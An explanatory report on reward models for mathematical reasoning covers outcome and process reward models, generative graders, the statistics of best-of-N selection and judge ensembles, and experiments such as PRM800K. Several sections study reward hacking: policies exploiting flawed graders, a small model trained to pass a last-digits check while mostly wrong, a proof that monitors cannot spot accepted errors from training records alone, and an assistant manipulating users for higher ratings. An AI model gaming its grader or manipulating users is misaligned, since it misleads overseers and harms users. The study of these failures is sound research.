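# Reward models for reasoning that no program can check, and how far human judgement transfers

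## Scoring solutions that no program can check

A reward model is a model trained to score solutions. Developers use the scores either to pick one solution out of several or to train the model that writes the solutions, called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of from examples to copy. In work on reasoning, the solutions are worked answers to problems, often in mathematics. They have many steps, and one bad step can invalidate the whole solution.

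How much a developer needs a reward model depends on the task. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one, Tim cancels a cable package that costs $60 a month and instead takes Netflix for $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus for $10 each, less a 20% discount on those two. He saves $34. An automatic checker, a program that decides whether an answer is correct, needs little more than one line of code for this task, to compare the last number in the solution with 34. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, checked GSM8K answers by exact string matching, which works because every answer is an integer. Training with such a checker is simple in outline. The policy writes many solutions to each problem, the checker marks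 each one 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes solutions like those marked 1 more likely.

A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational can't be scored by comparing its last line with an answer key, because the task already states the conclusion. The value lies in the steps, and no simple program can read ordinary mathematical prose and decide whether each step follows. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, but someone has to write the proof in Lean. Without a checker, training has no reward, and developers can't measure whether it worked. Rewarding final answers on other problems doesn't solve this problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws.

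Automatic checkers work for a fair range of tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic mathematics, formal proofs, code with unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one), factual questions with a database behind them, and games. Progress has been easiest on these tasks, and Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, offers the rule of thumb that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that checkers need problems with known solutions, and that most checkers give a single verdict at the end, which does little to show where a long solution went wrong.

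The line between the two kinds of task is also less sharp than the examples suggest. Many tasks have checks that work in only one direction. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how a program that fails a public unit test is wrong, while a program that passes may still be wrong in a way no test covers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the main advantage of a deterministic check is that it has no reward-model error, but acknowledges that an incorrect solution can pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives that exception more weight, since a policy can exploit a fully automatic score for web search or web navigation whenever the check differs from the goal. Answer keys can also be wrong. In one of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, six people drink a total of 9 + 8 + 5 cans out of 36. The key gives the number left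 as 11 instead of 14 because the reference solution adds a stray 3 to the cans drunk.

### Right answers and right reasoning

A more basic limit of checking only final answers is that the checker accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct even though the method is nonsense.

Uesato and colleagues measure wrong answers and wrong reasoning separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems where the method produces the wrong answer, which a program can compute. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems where the written reasoning still contains at least one wrong step, and they had to pay human annotators to find these steps. They care about trace error because checking final answers catches none of these mistakes. A teacher can easily filter out solutions with wrong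 answers before showing them to a class, but can't easily filter out right answers with bad explanations.

A wrong solution that the grader accepts is a false positive. A few false positives may be tolerable in arithmetic, since the user often wants only the number. In a proof, or an argument for a diagnosis or a research plan, the user mostly wants the reasoning.

### From labels to a score

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, such as right or wrong. Cobbe and colleagues, who called theirs a verifier, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a language model to predict the label. They accepted that some solutions with flawed reasoning would be labelled correct. In a field without answer keys, people have to supply even this single label. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, mathematical experts gave each proof 1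 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed.

The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, a number that training tries to make small. For one solution with label $y$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and score $r$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big].$$

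Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given solution. If the model gives a solution 0.9, the loss is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11, when the solution is right and $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3, when it is wrong, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss. Averaged over many solutions, the loss is smallest when the score equals the actual share of right solutions among those the model can't tell apart. People therefore read the score as a probability, though this is only safe for solutions like the ones in the training data.

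Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts outcome reward models (ORMs) with the reward models behind chatbots. A chatbot reward model learns from pairs of replies. A person picks the better reply, and training pushes its score above the other's. Only the gap between the scores matters, so a high score means "better than the alternative", and one of two bad proofs would still win. An ORM learns from an absolute label for each solution. In the common version, it makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), and every prediction is trained on the same label. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use the prediction at the last token as the solution's score.

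A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on the individual steps. With $K$ steps, labels $y_i$ and scores $r_i$, the loss is the same expression added up over the steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big].$$

Suppose the third step of a three-step solution is wrong, so the labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the PRM scores the steps 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The loss is 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.51, or 0.67, and most of it comes from the third step, which the PRM should have scored lower. An ORM would learn from the same solution only that something in it is wrong.

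Annotators need careful instructions to label the steps of a solution. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and had them mark the first step with a major mistake. A step qualified if its content was incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. All steps before the mark were labelled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones "incorrect". Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful, and used the labels only up to the first wrong step. They did this partly to limit the labelling work. Without an answer key, a person judging whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording where it is takes little extra work.

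To compare whole solutions, the step scores have to become one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, and read the product as the probability that every step is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take the minimum, on which a solution is as good as its weakest step. Lambert also lists the mean. The choice can reverse a ranking, as a comparison of the three-step solution above with a solution of eleven steps, each scored 0.9, makes plain:

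| Rule | Three steps: 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 | Eleven steps, each 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.342 | 0.314 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The product of the step scores ranks the short solution first, although one of its steps is more likely wrong than right. Small doubts lower the product more as a solution gets longer, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against solutions with many steps, though choosing the product or the minimum made little difference in their tests. The minimum has no such bias, but it depends on only one step. The mean looks the worst choice for proofs, since a fatal error among twenty good steps barely lowers it. The choice also depends on what the labels meant. Under the labelling of Uesato and colleagues, each score already covers all the steps so far, so the last score is an estimate for the whole solution, and multiplying the scores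 would count early doubts several times.

Human step labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have looked for substitutes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of step labels into human, automatic and mixed. The best-known automatic method, the Monte Carlo estimate, stops a solution after some step, has a model finish it many times, and averages the results. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each step. If three of the eight reach the right answer, the step gets a "soft" label of 3/8, or 0.375. The "hard" label, which they used for training, is 1 if any continuation succeeds. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search to reduce computation. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution, looks for the error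 in the second half if any succeed and in the first half if none do, and repeats.

This estimate measures the *value* of a step, its chance of leading to the right answer, which Liu and colleagues separate from whether the step is logically correct. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, which then gets a good label, and a correct step can lead into a calculation that the model can't finish. The bigger problem is that the results of the continuations have to be checked, in practice against an answer key. The Monte Carlo estimate therefore replaces the annotators only on problems that already have an automatic checker, and doesn't help with written proofs.

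### Graders that write before they score

The reward models described so far are classifiers that take in text and output a number. A generative grader is a language model that writes an analysis of the solution and then gives a score. Papers also call it a generative verifier or an LLM judge, the latter particularly when developers prompt an ordinary model without extra training.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained such a grader to go through a solution step by step and then answer the question whether it is correct with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". Because a single analysis can itself contain mistakes, they sample $K$ analyses $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of the same solution $y$ to problem $x$, normally 32, and average:

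$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_i).$$

One example is a problem about Tim's cable package. The solution being graded misses the word "each", so it prices Hulu and Disney Plus together at $8 instead of $16 and reaches an answer of $42. It reads smoothly, and a classifier scored it 0.999. The generative grader calculated the price of the bundle, found the mismatch, and gave an average score of 0.0015 across its analyses. One hand-picked case proves little about how either type performs in general, but it does show that writing an analysis lets the grader redo a calculation before scoring. Writing 32 analyses takes far more computing time than running a classifier once.

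A grader can also be trained by reinforcement learning, as Shao and colleagues did in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their grader lists the problems it finds in a proof and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ the expert's, so it gets half the full reward if it gives 0.5 to a proof the expert marked 1. The formula covers only the score, so a grader could invent errors and still get the full reward. The developers therefore had to add a separate check on the grader's analysis. Generative graders can also work on single steps, in which case they are PRMs that write an analysis before scoring.

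### What the score is for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates $N$ solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used $N=100$. Best-of-N does not change the policy, so it can only find a good solution if the policy can already generate one. Search methods also score unfinished solutions and continue only the strong ones.

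Reinforcement learning against a score changes the policy. It writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring solutions become more likely. After thousands of rounds the policy may write quite differently from before. In a common form, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

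where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $R$ the score, and the last term a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a frozen copy of the policy from before training. An ORM delivers its reward once, at the end of the solution; a PRM can deliver one after every step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, spell out the difficulty with this arrangement. The reward model learned from a finite set of solutions, and as the policy changes, it produces solutions less and less like them, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

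Three questions determine how far anyone can rely on such scores where no checker exists. The first is whether the judgement transfers. Experts can label only a small sample, so a reward model is of limited use unless it also works for subjects, difficulty levels and solution writers that were absent from its labels. The second is how sampling and search can use a score that is informative but sometimes wrong, and how much computation it justifies. The third is what goes wrong when a system searches or trains for high scores, and some of the highest go to solutions that the scorer overrates.

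## What theory says about selecting with an imperfect score

The quality of the solution that best-of-N selects depends on how reliably high scores go with good solutions. Under simple assumptions, which real graders only partly meet, basic probability theory can predict that quality exactly, including the point at which more samples stop helping.

### A score that correlates with quality

Suppose every solution to a problem has a true quality $G$ and a score $P$, both in standard deviations from their averages, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Quality then splits into a part that the score captures and a part that it misses:

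$$G=\rho P+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is normal noise independent of the score. Choosing the solution with the highest $P$ has no effect on $Z$, which still averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen solution is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}]=\rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big].$$

The largest of 100 standard normal numbers is about 2.5 on average. Selecting from 100 samples with a perfect score therefore gains 2.5 standard deviations over a random pick, while a score with $\rho=0.6$ gains 1.5. These gains correspond to roughly the 99th and 93rd percentiles of solutions. Drawing more samples improves the imperfect score's result only slowly. At $N=1{,}000$ the expected maximum is 3.24, so the imperfect score gains 1.9, and it needs about 40,000 samples to match the perfect score with 100.

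Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this formula and check it by simulation. The results stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the prediction with 20,000 trials per setting, and within 0.007 with 100,000. They also derive an approximation for large $N$, in which the imperfect score needs $N^{1/\rho^2}$ samples to match a perfect score with $N$. This gives 360,000 samples in the example above, but they warn that the approximation overstates the number needed at practical sample sizes.

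The simulations drew their data from the normal distribution, so they confirm the algebra but don't show whether the formula holds for real graders. With real graders, its predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. When Reddy M and Karmakar searched over programs in a small artificial language, a learned score with $\rho\approx0.5$ achieved 32% of what a perfect score would at $N=4{,}096$, where the formula predicts 50%. Language models judging Python code had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results but achieved 74% at $N=32$. Their scores were coarse and bunched together, which lowers the ordinary correlation even when the best solutions rank near the top. A correlation computed from ranks predicted the judges' results with a median error of 4 points, compared with 79 for the ordinary correlation, but it was still off by about 14 points on the programs in the artificial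 language.

The score also has to correlate with correctness among solutions to the *same* problem. A score that reflects only how easy a problem is will correlate with correctness across a benchmark but be useless for choosing between two attempts at one proof. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 chatbot prompts in which the overall correlation badly overstated the benefit of using the score to choose among four replies.

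### Graders that only accept or reject

Many graders return a pass or a fail. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $s$ the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct solutions it accepts) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of wrong solutions it accepts). The precision, meaning the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

On a hard problem with $p=0.05$, a grader with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ accepts 45 correct solutions and 95 wrong ones out of 1,000, for a precision of 32%. Although the grader judges nine in ten solutions correctly, about two thirds of those it accepts are wrong, because wrong solutions are so much more common.

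Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when a system draws $N$ solutions and submits a random one of those accepted. With $A=ps+(1-p)f$ as the share of solutions the grader accepts, the chance of submitting a correct solution is

$$S_N=\text{precision}\times\big[1-(1-A)^N\big].$$

The bracket is the chance that the grader accepts anything at all. It is the only part that depends on $N$, and it soon reaches 1:

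| Samples | At least one solution is correct | The submitted solution is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 30 | 79% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% |

Improving sensitivity hardly helps here. A grader that accepted every correct solution would reach a precision of 34%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would give 49%, and reaching 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

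The formula assumes independent samples and fixed error rates for each problem, so the ceiling changes with difficulty. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this by mixing easy and hard tasks. The same grader has a precision of 79% where 30% of solutions are correct and 8% where 1% are, so precision measured on easy problems doesn't predict precision on hard ones. The value of $f$ also depends on which model wrote the solutions. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o.

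### Checking the same solution again

An obvious remedy is to run the grader several times and keep only solutions that pass every time. If the runs erred independently, a wrong solution would pass all eight with probability $0.1^8$, but real runs share some of their errors. Suppose that 2% of wrong solutions pass every run, and that the rest pass each run independently at a rate that keeps the overall false-positive rate per run at 10%. Correct solutions pass each run independently with probability 0.9.

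| Passes required | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Precision | Precision if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.7% | 62% | 81% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.1% | 65% | 97% |
| 8 | 43% | 2.0% | 53% | over 99.9% |

Precision peaks at three passes. By then, further passes would catch almost none of the remaining wrong solutions, but each would reject a tenth of the remaining correct ones. Precision falls to 53% by the eighth pass and keeps falling. A majority vote avoids this loss because correct solutions almost always win, but the 2% that no pass catches still limit its precision to about 72%.

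Extra votes can also lower precision. Iyengar proves that, when samples are plentiful, this happens exactly when the votes raise the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Iyengar then used published verdicts from eight language-model judges, treating each call as going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a proportionally smaller increase. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though the average ceiling barely moved. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from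 57% to 64%. How much the judges' errors overlap evidently depends on the subject, so a developer has to measure it on solutions whose correctness is known.

### Why an ensemble keeps its shared errors

Using different judges instead of repeating one should reduce the overlap, and an ensemble, which averages the scores of several judges, relies on this. Afrin and Shihab work out how far it can go. Write judge $j$'s score for a solution as

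$$\text{score}_j=\text{quality}+c+u_j,$$

where $c$ is an error that all judges share and $u_j$ is the judge's own. If these are independent, the error of the average over $J$ judges has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}.$$

More judges shrink the second term and leave the first alone. If all of them overrate confident prose, so does their average.

The same result gives an effective number of judges. When each pair of judges has errors with correlation $r$, the average is as accurate as that of

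$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

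Best-of-N favours solutions that the average overrates. If judge errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab show that the average overstates the chosen solution's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$ in expectation, where $v$ is the variance of the average's error. This bound excludes any constant that the judges add to the score of every solution to a problem, since it can't affect the choice. For errors with a standard deviation of 1 and $N=100$, the limit is 3.0 for one judge. If we borrow the correlation of 0.39, the limit is 2.1 for nine judges and 1.9 for infinitely many. The actual overstatement may be much smaller.

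Disagreement among judges is a poor warning sign because it reflects only the $u_j$. If every judge overrates a solution by the same amount, their scores still agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal this shared error, because judges who overrate a solution by one point give the same scores as accurate judges rating a solution that is one point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality. A single stronger judge isn't quite enough, because random errors in its scores look the same as an error shared by all the others.

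### When more selection makes the result worse

In every theoretical model described so far, drawing more samples either helps or makes no difference. But developers have measured quality falling as selection gets stronger, and explaining this requires different assumptions about the score's errors.

One explanation concerns how often very large errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a score equal to true quality plus an error, and a policy trained with the KL penalty for drifting from the original policy. They prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no drift, yet be no better in true quality than the original.

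A policy can raise its average score while keeping the penalized KL divergence small by very occasionally producing enormously overrated outputs. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy that puts a probability of 1/1,000 on outputs with errors above 1,000 raises its average score by at least 1, with a divergence of about 0.006. If the probability is one in a million and the errors are above a million, the score still rises by at least 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00001. By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

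Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for chatbots. The scores looked approximately normal on text written by a language model, which suggests light tails, though one model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Their theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but training might never find them. Scores between 0 and 1, like those of most outcome reward models, can't produce this failure.

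Bounded scores give no such protection to best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. Squeezing all scores into a narrow range leaves the same solution on top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, therefore study the calibration of the ranking. Let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of solutions at score percentile $u$, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the chosen solution is then

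$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ shifts towards the top of the ranking. At $N=64$, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Best-of-N can get worse only if $Q$ decreases somewhere, so that solutions with higher scores are worse on average.

A small defect among the top scores can make selection less accurate as the number of samples grows. Suppose a solution's chance of being correct equals its score percentile, except that the top 1% are all wrong. A random pick is correct 49% of the time, best-of-10 81%, best-of-30 71%, and best-of-100 only 36%. The defect would hardly change an average over all solutions, and the grader would look excellent in a trial with ten samples. In general, a defect in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$, so good results at $N=32$ don't guarantee good results at $N=1{,}000$.

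Gui and colleagues derive what happens for several kinds of error when quality has an upper limit. The first three rows assume that errors are independent of quality.

| Errors in the score | Quality of the chosen solution as $N$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau |
| Student's *t* (heavy tails) | Eventually returns to that of a random pick |
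| Normal, with the widest spread for bad solutions | Can end up below a random pick |

The result in the last row can occur without heavy tails. If the grader's scores vary little for good proofs but widely for bad ones, the most extreme scores go to bad proofs. In one simulation that failed this way, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues examined how common such defects are by testing 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 solutions per problem. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a Python programming benchmark, solutions in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. With one model, results improved up to $N=2$ and then declined, while with three others, selection did harm from the second sample on. The ordinary measure, the share of pairs a model ranks correctly, identified the risky combinations about as well as the new tail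 statistic. That is reassuring for developers who only have the ordinary measure, but 32 samples can't reveal a defect in the top 1%.

### Defining reward hacking

Whether a decline of this kind counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies with

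$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes things worse in truth.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a plan above one that the owner likes more. This result depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans. Once all policies are allowed, including ones that choose at random, they prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. By this standard, practically every learned grader is hackable. But a grader counts as hackable if any change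 of policy would raise its score while lowering the true reward, and training may never come near such a change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the original policy, and it requires a threshold for how bad the outcome must be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the test formally: hacking occurs if the policy that is best by the proxy has a lower true reward than the original policy. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) instead define hacking as starting at the point beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy continues to rise. In the example with the faulty top 1%, best-of-30 is already hacking by this definition, because 71% is below the peak of 81%. It still beats the original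 policy's 49%, and selection does worse than a random pick only from about $N=70$.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for best-of-N, the true reward either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or changes direction once, whatever the true reward looks like. This appears too strong. Gui and colleagues prove only that the curve can't change direction more often than $Q$ does, and $Q$ may do so twice. Suppose no solution in the bottom half of scores is correct, 50% are correct between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 10% between the 90th and 99th, and 50% in the top 1%. Then best-of-4 is right 35% of the time, best-of-25 only 22%, and best-of-300 48%. A developer who stops at the first decline finds the best $N$ only if $Q$ has a single peak.

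### Training on an imperfect grader

The grader in the earlier example accepted two wrong solutions for every correct one, which sounds hopeless as a training signal. According to Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, it should work. They analyse GRPO, a common training method that compares each solution's reward with those of other solutions to the same problem. If $w$ is the share of wrong solutions that the policy writes, it changes over time as

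$$\dot w=-\eta\,\frac{s-f}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $s-f$ can change the sign. When the grader accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, the wrong ones die out, and grading errors merely slow this down. When it accepts wrong ones more often, they take over. For the example, $s-f$ is 0.8. Best-of-N has to get one particular choice right, whereas training averages over a great many solutions, so a difference in average reward is enough. The policy does have to write a correct solution now and then, or there is nothing to reinforce.

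Rad and colleagues saw the predicted switch at $s=f$ when they trained a small model to write Python and corrupted its rewards at random. Random corruption is the favourable case because no type of wrong solution passes more reliably than another. If one type always passes, it receives a reward of 1 while correct solutions average 0.9, and training will favour it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak test suites with their natural errors. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any of the three families it compared, as the theory predicts for $s>f$. But close to half of the reward given to wrong programs went to real bugs, which were concentrated on particular tasks.

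Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, state when training lowers correctness. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every correct solution and also some wrong ones. If it accepts a share $A$ of the policy's solutions, and a share $h$ of those are wrong, then $A(1-h)$ of all solutions are correct. Training raises $A$, but correctness falls whenever

$$A\,\dot h>(1-h)\,\dot A,$$

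that is, when the accepted solutions get worse faster than acceptance grows. For instance, if $A$ rises from 50% to 60% while $h$ goes from 20% to 40%, the reward improves and correctness drops from 40% to 36%. Accepted errors can feed on themselves, because the more of them the policy writes, the more they contribute to the next update. The process can also go the other way if the changes that favour correct solutions over rejected ones happen to favour them over accepted errors too.

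To demonstrate the failure, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This setup made cheating easy, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens elsewhere.

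Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor could have detected from the training record alone that the grader had accepted wrong answers, because the prompts, solutions, verdicts and gradients would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting the errors requires correctness labels from outside the grader.

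## Experiments with human step labels on problems whose answers are known

Researchers have mostly tested reward models on problems with answer keys, because the key provides an easy, independent check on correctness, even though it also means these problems don't need a reward model. A typical experiment trains a reward model on mathematics, uses it to choose among many solutions to a new problem, and compares the final answer of the chosen solution with the key. The reward model isn't given the key when it chooses, so the test resembles a task without one. The experiments also address whether paying people to label single steps produces a better reward model than labelling whole solutions automatically.

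### A first comparison on school arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison, on GSM8K. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on the dataset's worked solutions and sampled 96 solutions to each problem. They trained their ORM on some 680,000 samples from about 7,100 training problems, which a program labelled by string matching. Human labelling was much slower. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualification test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. This left 1,560 annotated solutions with 9,856 step labels. Because this was so little data, they started the PRM from the ORM's trained parameters. The comparison therefore measures what a small amount of human labelling adds to an ORM.

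To choose a solution, the system grouped the 96 samples by final answer, added up the scores in each group, and took the best-scoring solution from the group with the largest total. This method did about one percentage point better than plain best-of-N, but it needs final answers that a program can compare, so it wouldn't work for proofs. The baseline was majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and ignores scores.

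| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

The lower end of each range counts only solutions that both raters found flawed, and the upper end counts those that at least one rater did. Both reward models clearly beat majority voting on final answers. They differ from each other by only about nine of the 1,319 test problems and about two of the 200 solutions that raters read for each method. The PRM's score also worked as a measure of confidence. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

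More surprisingly, the ORM's predictions on 162 held-out solutions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77% of the time, even though it was trained on outcome labels. These give every step of a solution the same label, which depends only on the final answer. Part of the gap is unavoidable. If a five-step solution goes wrong at the fourth step, its outcome labels are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and its step labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the first three steps contain no sign of the coming mistake. But Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern at the last step alone, where the two labels differ only if a right answer follows flawed reasoning. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

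Training the policy directly on final answers had no such benefit. After reinforcement learning with the answer key as the only reward, 19.8% of the policy's right answers contained flawed reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the policy that imitated worked solutions, although the two had similar shares of right answers. Uesato and colleagues print one example, deliberately chosen as a bad one. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The policy correctly calculates six masks a day, but then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two, and gets the right answer, 12. Rewarding the ORM's score instead of the final answer reduced flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, with an ORM choosing among the samples in both cases.

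Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step in a calculation rarely leads to the right answer. A model that learns to predict right answers therefore also learns a good deal about which steps are right. In other domains, bad steps can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and nothing in those ratings would train an ORM to score the manipulation lower.

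### PRM800K

Half a year later, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, GPT-4, on harder problems and with about eighty times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They kept 500 problems for testing, now known as MATH-500.

A reward model learns little from solutions with obvious mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore mostly showed annotators *convincing wrong answers*, solutions that the current PRM scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of them. The team collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each one. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached a correct answer, though 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

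For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the PRM chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM clearly beat both. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples, $N$. A larger $N$ makes the result depend more on the solutions each model scores highest, which suggests that the ORM overrated more of those solutions than the PRM did. Results on the easiest problems support this explanation, because the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as samples were added, while the PRM's did not.

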